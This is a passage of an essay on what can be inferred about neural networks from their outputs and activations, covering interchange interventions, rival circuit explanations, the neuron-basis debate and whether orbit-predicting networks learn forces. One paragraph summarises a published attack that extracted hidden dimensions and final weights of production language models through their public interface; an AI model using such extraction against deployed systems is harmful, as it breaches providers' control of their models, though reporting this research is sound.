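Some results about neural networks seem to contradict Moore's, because they show that almost everything inside a network can be inferred from its outputs. These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total.

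In *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994), the mathematician Charles Fefferman studied networks whose units apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. He proved that, apart from special cases, the exact outputs for all inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and all the weights and biases, except for two kinds of change that leave the outputs the same. We can swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections, or reverse the signs of a unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it. The sign reversals cancel because changing the sign of the function's input changes only the sign of its output.

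David Rolnick and Konrad Kording developed a method that works by sending a network inputs and recording its outputs, in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020). Their units apply a simpler function, ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with a single such unit might compute

*y* = 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4)

The output is 0 until *x* reaches 2, and then rises by 6 for every unit of *x*. The bend at 2 shows where the unit switches on, and the slope is the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. The graph does not reveal the two weights separately, since 6 × max(0, *x* − 2) has the same graph. In larger networks, each unit produces a boundary in the space of inputs where the slope of the output changes. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier ones. Rolnick and Kording used these bends to work out which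 unit belonged to which layer, and proved that in many cases the method recovers the whole network, except for the order of the units and the scaling of their weights.

These results are consistent with Moore's because they assume that the system is a network of a certain kind. The graph with the bend at 2 could also come from a short program that returns 0 when *x* is below 2 and 6*x* − 12 otherwise. Or it could come from a network with two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, or from one with an extra unit that never switches on. The theorems exclude both of these networks as special cases. As with the parity machine, an observer can identify one member of a class from its outputs only after fixing the class and ruling out redundant parts.

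Engineers' public descriptions of a commercial AI system often supply that assumption. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues relied on such descriptions in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model calculates a score for every possible next piece of text by applying its final weights to a much smaller set of hidden quantities. If there are *h* hidden quantities and each prompt's scores form one row of a table, at most *h* rows can be independent, and the rest are combinations of them. Miller's thirst table is the case where *h* is 1. The researchers reconstructed the scores of two older OpenAI models from their public interface and found 1,024 hidden quantities in ada and 2,048 in babbage.

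They also recovered the final table of weights for less than 20 dollars, but only up to a symmetry. Anyone can mix the hidden quantities together in a reversible way and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any score. With a thousand hidden quantities, the scores determine how many there are but not which combinations of them the network treats as separate, whereas with thirst only the choice of unit was left open. A network's owner can read all its weights directly from a file, but researchers with that access have still found rival circuits for the same task.

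## What remains unobservable when every part of a neural network can be measured?

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, and its owner can look at every step of it. The weights are in a file. For any input, a program can record the activation of every unit, which is the number the unit passes on. It can also replace an activation with another number partway through and let the rest of the calculation run. Researchers who study networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. Hodgkin and Huxley had to change the sea water around a nerve fibre to separate two currents. Interpretability researchers have it much easier because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, their measurements are exact and they can repeat any experiment perfectly.

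Weights and activations are observable in the physicist's sense, but a complete record of them explains very little. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, we understand the simple arithmetic that each unit does, but not why all this arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels. The highest is the task, such as adding two numbers. The lowest is the implementation, which for a network is a very long list of multiplications and additions. Between them is the algorithm, the steps that lead from the question to the answer. The file of weights fully specifies the implementation, but it contains no statement that the network adds column by column and carries a digit, so any claim that it does is a model statement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the variables of such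 an algorithm features, and compare them to subatomic particles that physicists had to posit.

The comparison between features and molecules is only partly right. A molecule is separate from the gauge, whereas a feature is a function of the activations, and anyone who knows which function can calculate it. But nobody can read off from the activations which of countless possible functions the rest of the calculation depends on, or what those functions represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a unit or a combination of units, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

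### Swapping activations

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher proposes that it first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. This hypothesis implies nothing about any activation until the researcher supplies a rule such as "the activation of unit *U* equals *a* + *b*". This is a correspondence rule because it connects a term of the algorithm to a measurable number.

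The researcher could check the rule by reading *U* for many inputs. But even a perfect match would not show that the network uses *U*. Like the barometer and the storm, a unit could track *a* + *b* without affecting the output. Probes, simple predictors that researchers train to read a quantity from the activations, have the same limitation. A better test is to intervene:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 4. The output is 7, and *U* is 3.
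2. Run it on 5, 3 and 6. The output is 14, and *U* is 8.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 4 again, but set *U* to 8 partway through.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 to 8 and gives 12, which is wrong for both problems. Other hypotheses about *U* predict other outputs.

| What *U* carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| *a* alone | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 |
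| The total | 14 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 7 |

Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the algorithm and the network respond alike to all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is much stricter than comparing outputs, which is the only test possible on a sealed machine.

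The swap test does not always pick out one algorithm. A variable may be spread over several units, so researchers also look for combinations of units that carry it. A second network, for example, has two units, *P* = *a* + *b* + *c* and *Q* = *a* + *b* − *c*, and its output is a copy of *P*. Half of *P* + *Q* equals *a* + *b*, and half of *P* − *Q* equals *c*. On the input 1, 2 and 4, *P* is 7 and *Q* is −1, which gives 3 for *a* + *b* and 4 for *c*. To replace the 3 with an 8 and keep the 4, the researcher sets *P* to 12 and *Q* to 4. The output is 12, so the two-step algorithm passes this swap, and it will pass every other.

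Yet the obvious description of this network is that it adds all three numbers at once and ignores *Q*. Deleting *Q* does not show which description is correct, because both predict that the output stays at 7. Under the two-step description, the deletion changes 3 and 4 into 3.5 and 3.5, which also add up to 7. No intervention on these two units can refute either description. We may prefer the one-step description because it is simpler, but the activations are compatible with both.

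### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this problem is. They trained networks so small that a computer could list the possible explanations of each one. An explanation had to state which algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step takes place. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it learned XOR, the logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

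The first of two strategies, "where-then-what", starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs with everything else removed. The researcher then interprets each unit in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The interpretation must be consistent, giving the same answer whether the researcher calculates with the activations and then translates the result, or translates first and then calculates with the gates.

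An even smaller XOR network shows what this requires. One unit, *U*, adds the inputs *A* and *B*. The other, *V*, subtracts 1 from their sum and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is *U* − 2*V*.

| *A* | *B* | *U* | *V* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*V* is clearly an AND gate. *U* takes three values, so the researcher has to decide which of them count as "on". If any value above 0 counts, *U* is an OR gate, and the output is on when *U* is on and *V* is off. If only 2 counts, *U* is a second AND gate, but then both gates are off in the first two rows, where the outputs differ. Only the first reading fits this network, whereas many readings fit a network with more units.

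In their first network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts from the algorithm. XOR can be computed as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", and the intermediate steps differ. The researcher picks a candidate and searches for groups of units that match its steps under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidates on the same network, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

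The team repeated the experiment with other logic gates and other random starting weights. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation under the second strategy, and none did under the first. The figures for the first strategy are underestimates because the team counted only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

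Some of these rivals are more troubling than others. Suppose a bridge hangs from four cables and any three would hold it. All four cables share the load, so it would be odd to single out one of the four sets of three as the real mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may be alternatives only in this sense. Two different algorithms for the same network conflict more seriously, and the second strategy found them even though it uses interventions.

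XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has few ways to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. This fits the thirst example, in which more measures of the rat's behaviour left fewer rival accounts. But the problem remained when the team trained a larger network on a harder task, telling handwritten noughts from ones. They searched its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' results. Any of these circuits can be joined to the layers before it, so at least as many circuits reproduce the results of the whole network.

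### When the mapping can be anything

In the second addition network, the researcher did some of the arithmetic outside the network, adding 8 and 4 to find the new value of *P*. A more complicated rule for translating between activations and variables could do far more of the computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as the swapped-in values come from real inputs or earlier swaps.

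The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some pattern of activations in every layer. The network needs enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks nearly meet these conditions.

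The second and third conditions help explain why the theorem holds. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input, so a complicated enough translation can calculate any variable of any algorithm from it. After a swap, the translation has to turn the new variables back into activations. Since at least one pattern produces each output, the translation can map the new variables to a pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires.

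The team also trained such translations. One task was to predict the next word of a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, for example, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The team compared it with networks from the Pythia family of language models, which had between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a complicated translation, the interchange accuracy was perfect at every size for networks that still had random weights and could not do the task at all.

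A simpler, linear translation, which only multiplies activations by constants and adds them up, gave a more believable result. In the largest network, its accuracy rose during training roughly as the network learned the task. Sutter and colleagues admitted that this inclined them towards linear translations, but said they could not formally justify the preference.

Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences had the same form. If any function counts as a translation, the claim that some translation fits the algorithm has almost no content. Researchers who admit only linear translations respond much as Lewis did when he admitted only natural properties. This restriction helps but does not guarantee a single answer, since the two-step description of *P* and *Q* used a linear translation.

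The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new cases. In another of the team's experiments, one algorithm never scored above about 50 per cent, whichever translation they trained. The mango translation's accuracy was low when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Researchers can therefore guard against a translation that has merely memorised its examples by fitting it on some inputs and testing it on inputs of a different kind, where it will probably fail.

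### Choosing among explanations that fit

Rival explanations have also appeared in ordinary research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation looked valid, but their proposed mechanisms contradicted each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think philosophers of science have already worked out how to choose in such cases. They list a dozen or so virtues of explanations and give most weight to three. A good explanation is simple. It is fruitful, which means that it predicts results that nobody had when they proposed it. And it is hard to vary, so that changing a detail makes it worse. They express the last virtue as a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

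log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity

This is close to the Akaike criterion that Sober applied to chimpanzees, but with a broader measure of complexity than the number of parameters. Like that criterion, it works best when the rival explanations fit the data unequally well. All 85 XOR circuits give the right outputs, so the first term is the same for each and only complexity can separate them. Méloux and colleagues doubted that complexity is enough. They found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and asked whether anyone should dismiss a quite different account because it has one more unit.

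Fruitfulness is more promising, and the test with new names is one example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour a method called compact proofs, in which a researcher uses the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Running the network on every input would also prove this, but would take far too long for most tasks. Only a correct explanation allows a much shorter proof that still gives a figure close to the network's true accuracy. For XOR, checking all four inputs is already a short proof, so an explanation adds little. Nobody yet knows how to get useful compact proofs for large networks.

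In their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a right answer. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer and its outputs match the network's outputs. This is a reasonable goal, but comparing a step with an activation requires translating one into the other, so we still have to decide which translations to allow.

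Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. They can treat a neuron's firing as a single step when explaining a brain circuit, and also explain the firing itself by ion channels. Artificial networks may also have more than one valid decomposition. Some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. If they allow a longer list, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. This is a problem only if one list is expected to be correct. Williams and colleagues hold a form of explanatory pluralism, in which researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need a different decomposition from those who want to detect deception.

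This is a good answer to the splitting of features. It is less convincing about XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level, for the same purpose and by the same standard. They also consider a less demanding reply, that an explanation need only help people predict and control the network, and that several explanations can do so. Physicists likewise use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which look quite different, but they know that the two always make the same predictions. Two circuits that agree on every input in a test may disagree on an untested input, and at most one of them can then be right about what the network will do.

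Williams and colleagues also call the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research "at best, misleading". Researchers who alter an activation judge the result by what the network then does, so they are already studying behaviour. Behaviour can also suggest which algorithm to look for. If a network that adds long numbers goes wrong mostly when there are many digits to carry, it probably handles carrying as a separate step, and a researcher can infer this before examining any activations. Researchers might also distinguish some of the XOR explanations by feeding the networks unusual inputs, such as 0.4, and comparing their outputs with what each circuit gives.

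### Are neurons the right parts?

Much of the difficulty comes from variables that are spread over many units, or neurons. If each neuron had one understandable function, the translation could be as simple as matching each neuron to a variable. In late 2026, researchers argued about how close language networks come to this.

The accepted view had been that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic (2023) reached this conclusion because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these overlapping concepts.

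Doubts about this view grew in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language network's calculations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition but now thought that researchers had misread the evidence.

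Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate units, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these units have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things make sense once we know how they developed. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

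Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a related network. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied, the network's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given such a description, another AI system could distinguish, with 95 per cent accuracy, passages that made the neuron fire from random text. Some neurons did have several unrelated functions.

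Whether a neuron has one job depends partly on whether we look at its inputs or its output. Each time a neuron in a language network fires, it adds the same fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the running calculation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, therefore looked at what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One of their neurons responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. Its inputs make it look like a mixture, as with the cat and car neuron, but in both cases it does the same job of making the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

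That figure and Cammarata's measure different things. A neuron could serve one function at one time and an unrelated one at another, without ever serving both at once. The two figures suggest similar conclusions, but they do not confirm each other the way Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number did.

It is also unclear how far the results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 networks of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest network to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one predicted word may therefore have to mention far more neurons in the largest network than in the smallest, even if each has a clear function. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors,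 2026) suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors expects little superposition in the neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes.

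If most neurons do have one job, researchers will have a good reason to prefer simple translations to the complicated ones that Sutter and colleagues trained, which are probably just a way of fitting the algorithm to anything. The rival interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted are harder to rule out. Their first strategy gave every logic gate its own neuron and still produced hundreds of interpretations for each circuit. A description that predicts how strongly a neuron fires on new text would rule out many readings that a simple "on" or "off" allows, but it would not settle which neurons belong to the circuit for a given task. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually have something to do with that fact, but that researchers generally have to change many of them before the network gets the fact wrong.

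## Do neural networks trained to predict learn the law or the mechanism behind it?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network has learned the descriptive law or the mechanism, because physicists know both. Kepler's laws describe a planet's path and timing, and Newton's theory attributes both to gravity. A network that has learned to predict a planet's next position could be calculating it from Kepler's laws or from the gravitational force.

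A neural network could predict a planet's next position by continuing a curve. The planet's past positions determine an ellipse with the star at one focus. Kepler's second law, that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then gives the planet's next position on the ellipse.

Or it could calculate a force. The last two positions show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. With no force it would move by the same amount again, but the star's pull bends its path. For a short time step Δ*t*,

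next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration 1. In a time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. Gravity takes 0.04 off the first coordinate, so the planet moves to (0.980, 0.199) instead.

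If a researcher simulates planets attracted only by their star, both calculations give the right answer, so accurate predictions can't show which one the network performs. A network might not even learn an ellipse. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical mechanical neural network, presented to Kepler's emperor, that fits curves to the observed motion of Mars without assuming any orbit in space.

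### Five laws of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the sun's mass, and the simulations left out the gravitational pull between planets. The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

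To find out whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, the team fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a new task. A small set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, and the way a network extends it depends on which cases it treats as alike. The team called their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes that read activations, it looks only at behaviour:

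1. Choose a simple function of the planet's true state, meaning the masses and the relative position and velocity.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of that function.
3. Record what the copy predicts for new orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 functions, and compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state.

If the network extrapolates from the state, it should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It often made different predictions for such orbits, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

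The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. Newton's law gives its size as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of planet and star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The team also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five random samples. Apart from a constant factor, the formulas were as follows.

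| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five do not even contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The network certainly failed to predict forces by Newton's law, but the evidence is too weak to support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it extrapolates as if it made up a different law for each sample. All five were random samples of predictions from a single fine-tuned network, which is one fixed function. The search probably returned the five unrelated formulas in the table because no short formula fits that function well, not because the network contains five laws.

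Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions, even though the oracle did not calculate with that law. The oracle found the two known cases whose states were most similar to the new one and based its prediction on their forces. Symbolic regression gives a descriptive law of a predictor's outputs. Recovering that law does not show that the predictor used it, because a predictor can produce the right outputs by looking them up, as Block's conversation machine does.

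The team ran similar tests on two simpler worlds, a marker moving along a row of squares and the board game Othello. They gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few of the labels. Two scores, each with a maximum of 1, measured whether the networks gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and whether they gave different labels to different states. An Othello transformer whose chosen moves were legal 99.9 per cent of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. On a row of five squares, the trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike when the same next moves were legal on both.

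Even so, the Othello network learned a good deal about the board by predicting moves. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more tiles, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network that had not first been trained on games. The inductive bias scores did not reflect this improvement.

### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Every bin had its own list of 768 numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from the training data which bins were neighbours, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from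 these lists, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

Liu and colleagues argued that a network with such a poor map of space can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute forces. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have encoded precise information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a way that a linear probe misses. They have better evidence that the bins make learning harder. In experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, the shortfall in R² grew with the number of bins and shrank with the amount of data. Doubling the bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

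They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers, but when a network's predictions became its next inputs, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training prevented this, and the new networks then predicted orbits better than networks with bins.

The team also varied the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. In Newton's mechanics two are enough, as in the formula for the next position. They trained linear probes to read the force and its components from the activations. They did the same for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and for an arrow that shows which way the ellipse points and how elongated it is. These are the best scores (R²) from any layer.

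| Context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The names exaggerate the contrast, since both quantities are fairly readable in both networks. The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately, which the team attributed to an ellipse through many points being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by their predictions would therefore have favored the one in which force was harder to read.

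Shortening the context also could not have fixed the original network. Liu and colleagues gave every star in their simulation the same mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. In the earlier simulation, the stars' masses differed by up to a factor of ten. The pull of an unknown star cannot be calculated from two of the planet's positions, because at least three are needed to measure how far its path has bent.

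### Did the fine-tuning destroy the physics?

The two studies also disagree because the first tests what a network does after further training, while the second examines its activations without that training. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the further training itself caused the first study's poor result.

They repeated the orbit experiment and tested the network on 50 sets of simulations with conditions outside the training range, first with a linear probe and then by fine-tuning. The probe on the unaltered network gave forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. The same kind of probe applied directly to the input positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the force calculation. After they fine-tuned all the network's weights, its correlation was 0.05. The planet's speed and its distance from the star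 had become harder to read from the activations, while mass was as readable as before.

Internò and colleagues blamed the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This objection applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. But Vafa and colleagues derived the five formulas from the larger dataset, which they describe as covering stars of many masses.

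The unaltered network did not contain Newton's whole law either, as far as the probe could show. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/*r*² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/*r*², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance. A sum of two terms generally does not double in this way. The probe's predictions were also off by about a quarter on average.

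Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it had not. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues trained on a simulated supernova predicted it well, and probes on the unaltered networks found almost no trace of its energy. After fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy rose to 0.71, because the network had learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning. So neither success nor failure after fine-tuning reliably shows what a network had learned before. The inductive bias probe does show how a network will perform when people adapt it to a new task, which is how they commonly use such networks.

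### A readable force and a used force

Even a perfect score from a linear probe would show only that the force can be decoded from the network's activations, not that the network uses it to predict the next position. The network uses this information if its output depends on it.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured separately whether a quantity, such as energy, can be read from a network's activations and whether the network uses it. They first found the direction in the activations along which the quantity is most readable. Then, in an interchange intervention, they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a different state and checked whether the output changed in step with it. A correlation near 1 means that the network uses the quantity, and a correlation near 0 means that the replacement made no systematic difference.

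In a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum, a probe could read the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation measuring whether the network used it was −0.01. For a planet under Newton's inverse-square force, the figures were 0.80 and −0.02. This is not very surprising, because a network can predict the next state from position and velocity without working out the energy. The results show that a probe can score highly for a quantity that the network doesn't measurably use.

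A network may use a quantity even when the correlation is near zero. Liao and Cao point out that if the network stores several copies, overwriting one leaves the others in place. The test can also mislead when a quantity is a simple linear function of the output, because overwriting it then changes the output directly, whether or not the network relied on it.

This second problem affects the two-position network. The formula for the next position can be rearranged to give the acceleration:

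acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × present position + previous position) ÷ Δ*t*²

For the planet on the circular orbit, the first coordinate gives (0.980 − 2 + 0.980) ÷ 0.04 = −1, the correct value. So if a network's activations contain its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can get the force by adding and subtracting them, even if the network never calculated a force. This could account for much of the score of 0.999, though perhaps not all of it, because the approximation is poor when a planet passes close to its star and one step covers a large part of the orbit. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to find out.

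Probe scores should also be compared with scores from untrained networks. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, searched networks for a quantity that stays constant as a pendulum swings. The quantities found in three trained networks all had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy, but those found in six untrained networks had correlations as high as 0.908. Bao got better evidence by correcting the trained networks' version of energy, which drifted when they predicted many steps ahead. Pushing it back towards its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3 per cent. Most random corrections of the same kind made the error much worse, though in one of the three networks a few worked better than the energy correction.

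Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, found the opposite in simulated fluids. A probe read one property of the flow almost perfectly from the activations, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed nothing in the output. This result was exploratory and fell outside Modgil's preregistered tests. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in video-generating networks, the layers where physical information is easiest to read are not the ones where intervening changes the video most.

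A swap like those that test for causal abstraction could show whether a network that predicts orbits uses the force or continues an ellipse. The researcher would replace the network's value for the force when the acceleration is 1 with its value from a moment when the acceleration is 0.5. If the network uses the force, the planet at (1, 0) should next appear at about (1.000, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199). If it continues an ellipse, changing the force should make no difference, but changing the arrow that describes the ellipse should send the planet along a different curve. The researcher would have to make the swap in an early layer, before the next position is readable, to avoid changing the output directly.

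### A map behind bad directions

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and others ran this kind of test on a network they had trained to predict taxi routes, using random routes through Manhattan. The network made legal turns 99 per cent of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible streets. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations, and showed that the network uses this information. They changed the stored position to an intersection next to the destination but left the route the network had received unaltered. They then checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from the new position. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections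 they could test, it would in at least one case.

The bad directions had another cause. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and on long routes the signal for the correct intersection weakened until the signal for a wrong one was sometimes stronger. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the tendency to make illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so a network that confuses one with another will often still make a legal turn. The Othello network may group boards with the same legal moves for a similar reason. If so, the grouping does not show that the network fails to represent the board.

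This result weakens any argument that a network lacks a mechanism because it behaves badly, including the argument from bad force predictions. The orbit network's good behaviour doesn't require us to infer a force either, because an ellipse was enough for its task. The taxi network, by contrast, could hardly have reached thousands of destinations without some record of where it was.

### Where equal accuracy stops being equal

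Two networks that predict ordinary orbits equally well may make different predictions after an unusual event, such as a comet striking a planet and changing its velocity. A calculation from force will be right again once it has two positions from after the collision. An ellipse fitted to the last hundred positions will be wrong for much longer, because most of them belong to the old orbit. A collision would therefore be a useful test of the network with the long context, but it would reveal little about the one with two positions, which should recover quickly however it works because it has no access to the old orbit.

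Liu and colleagues suggest that networks which learn the force will cope better with situations unlike their training data, but they did not test this. Liao and Cao found evidence for the general idea in other systems. They took networks from which a probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly and compared their accuracy outside the training range. Two of these networks differed in accuracy by a factor of seven. The probe scores could not have predicted this because they were all the same, but the measure of use predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.97.

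Success at a task can likewise hide a faulty internal model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied networks that learn to control simple machines, such as a cart with a pole to balance, partly by predicting what each action will do. Some that worked from camera images controlled the machines well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one type of network, they removed the parts that had learned to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the internal predictions alone. Performance on the cart and on a pendulum fell sharply because the removed parts had been compensating for the bad predictions.

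## Do internal explanations of AI systems predict behaviour better than behavioural tests?

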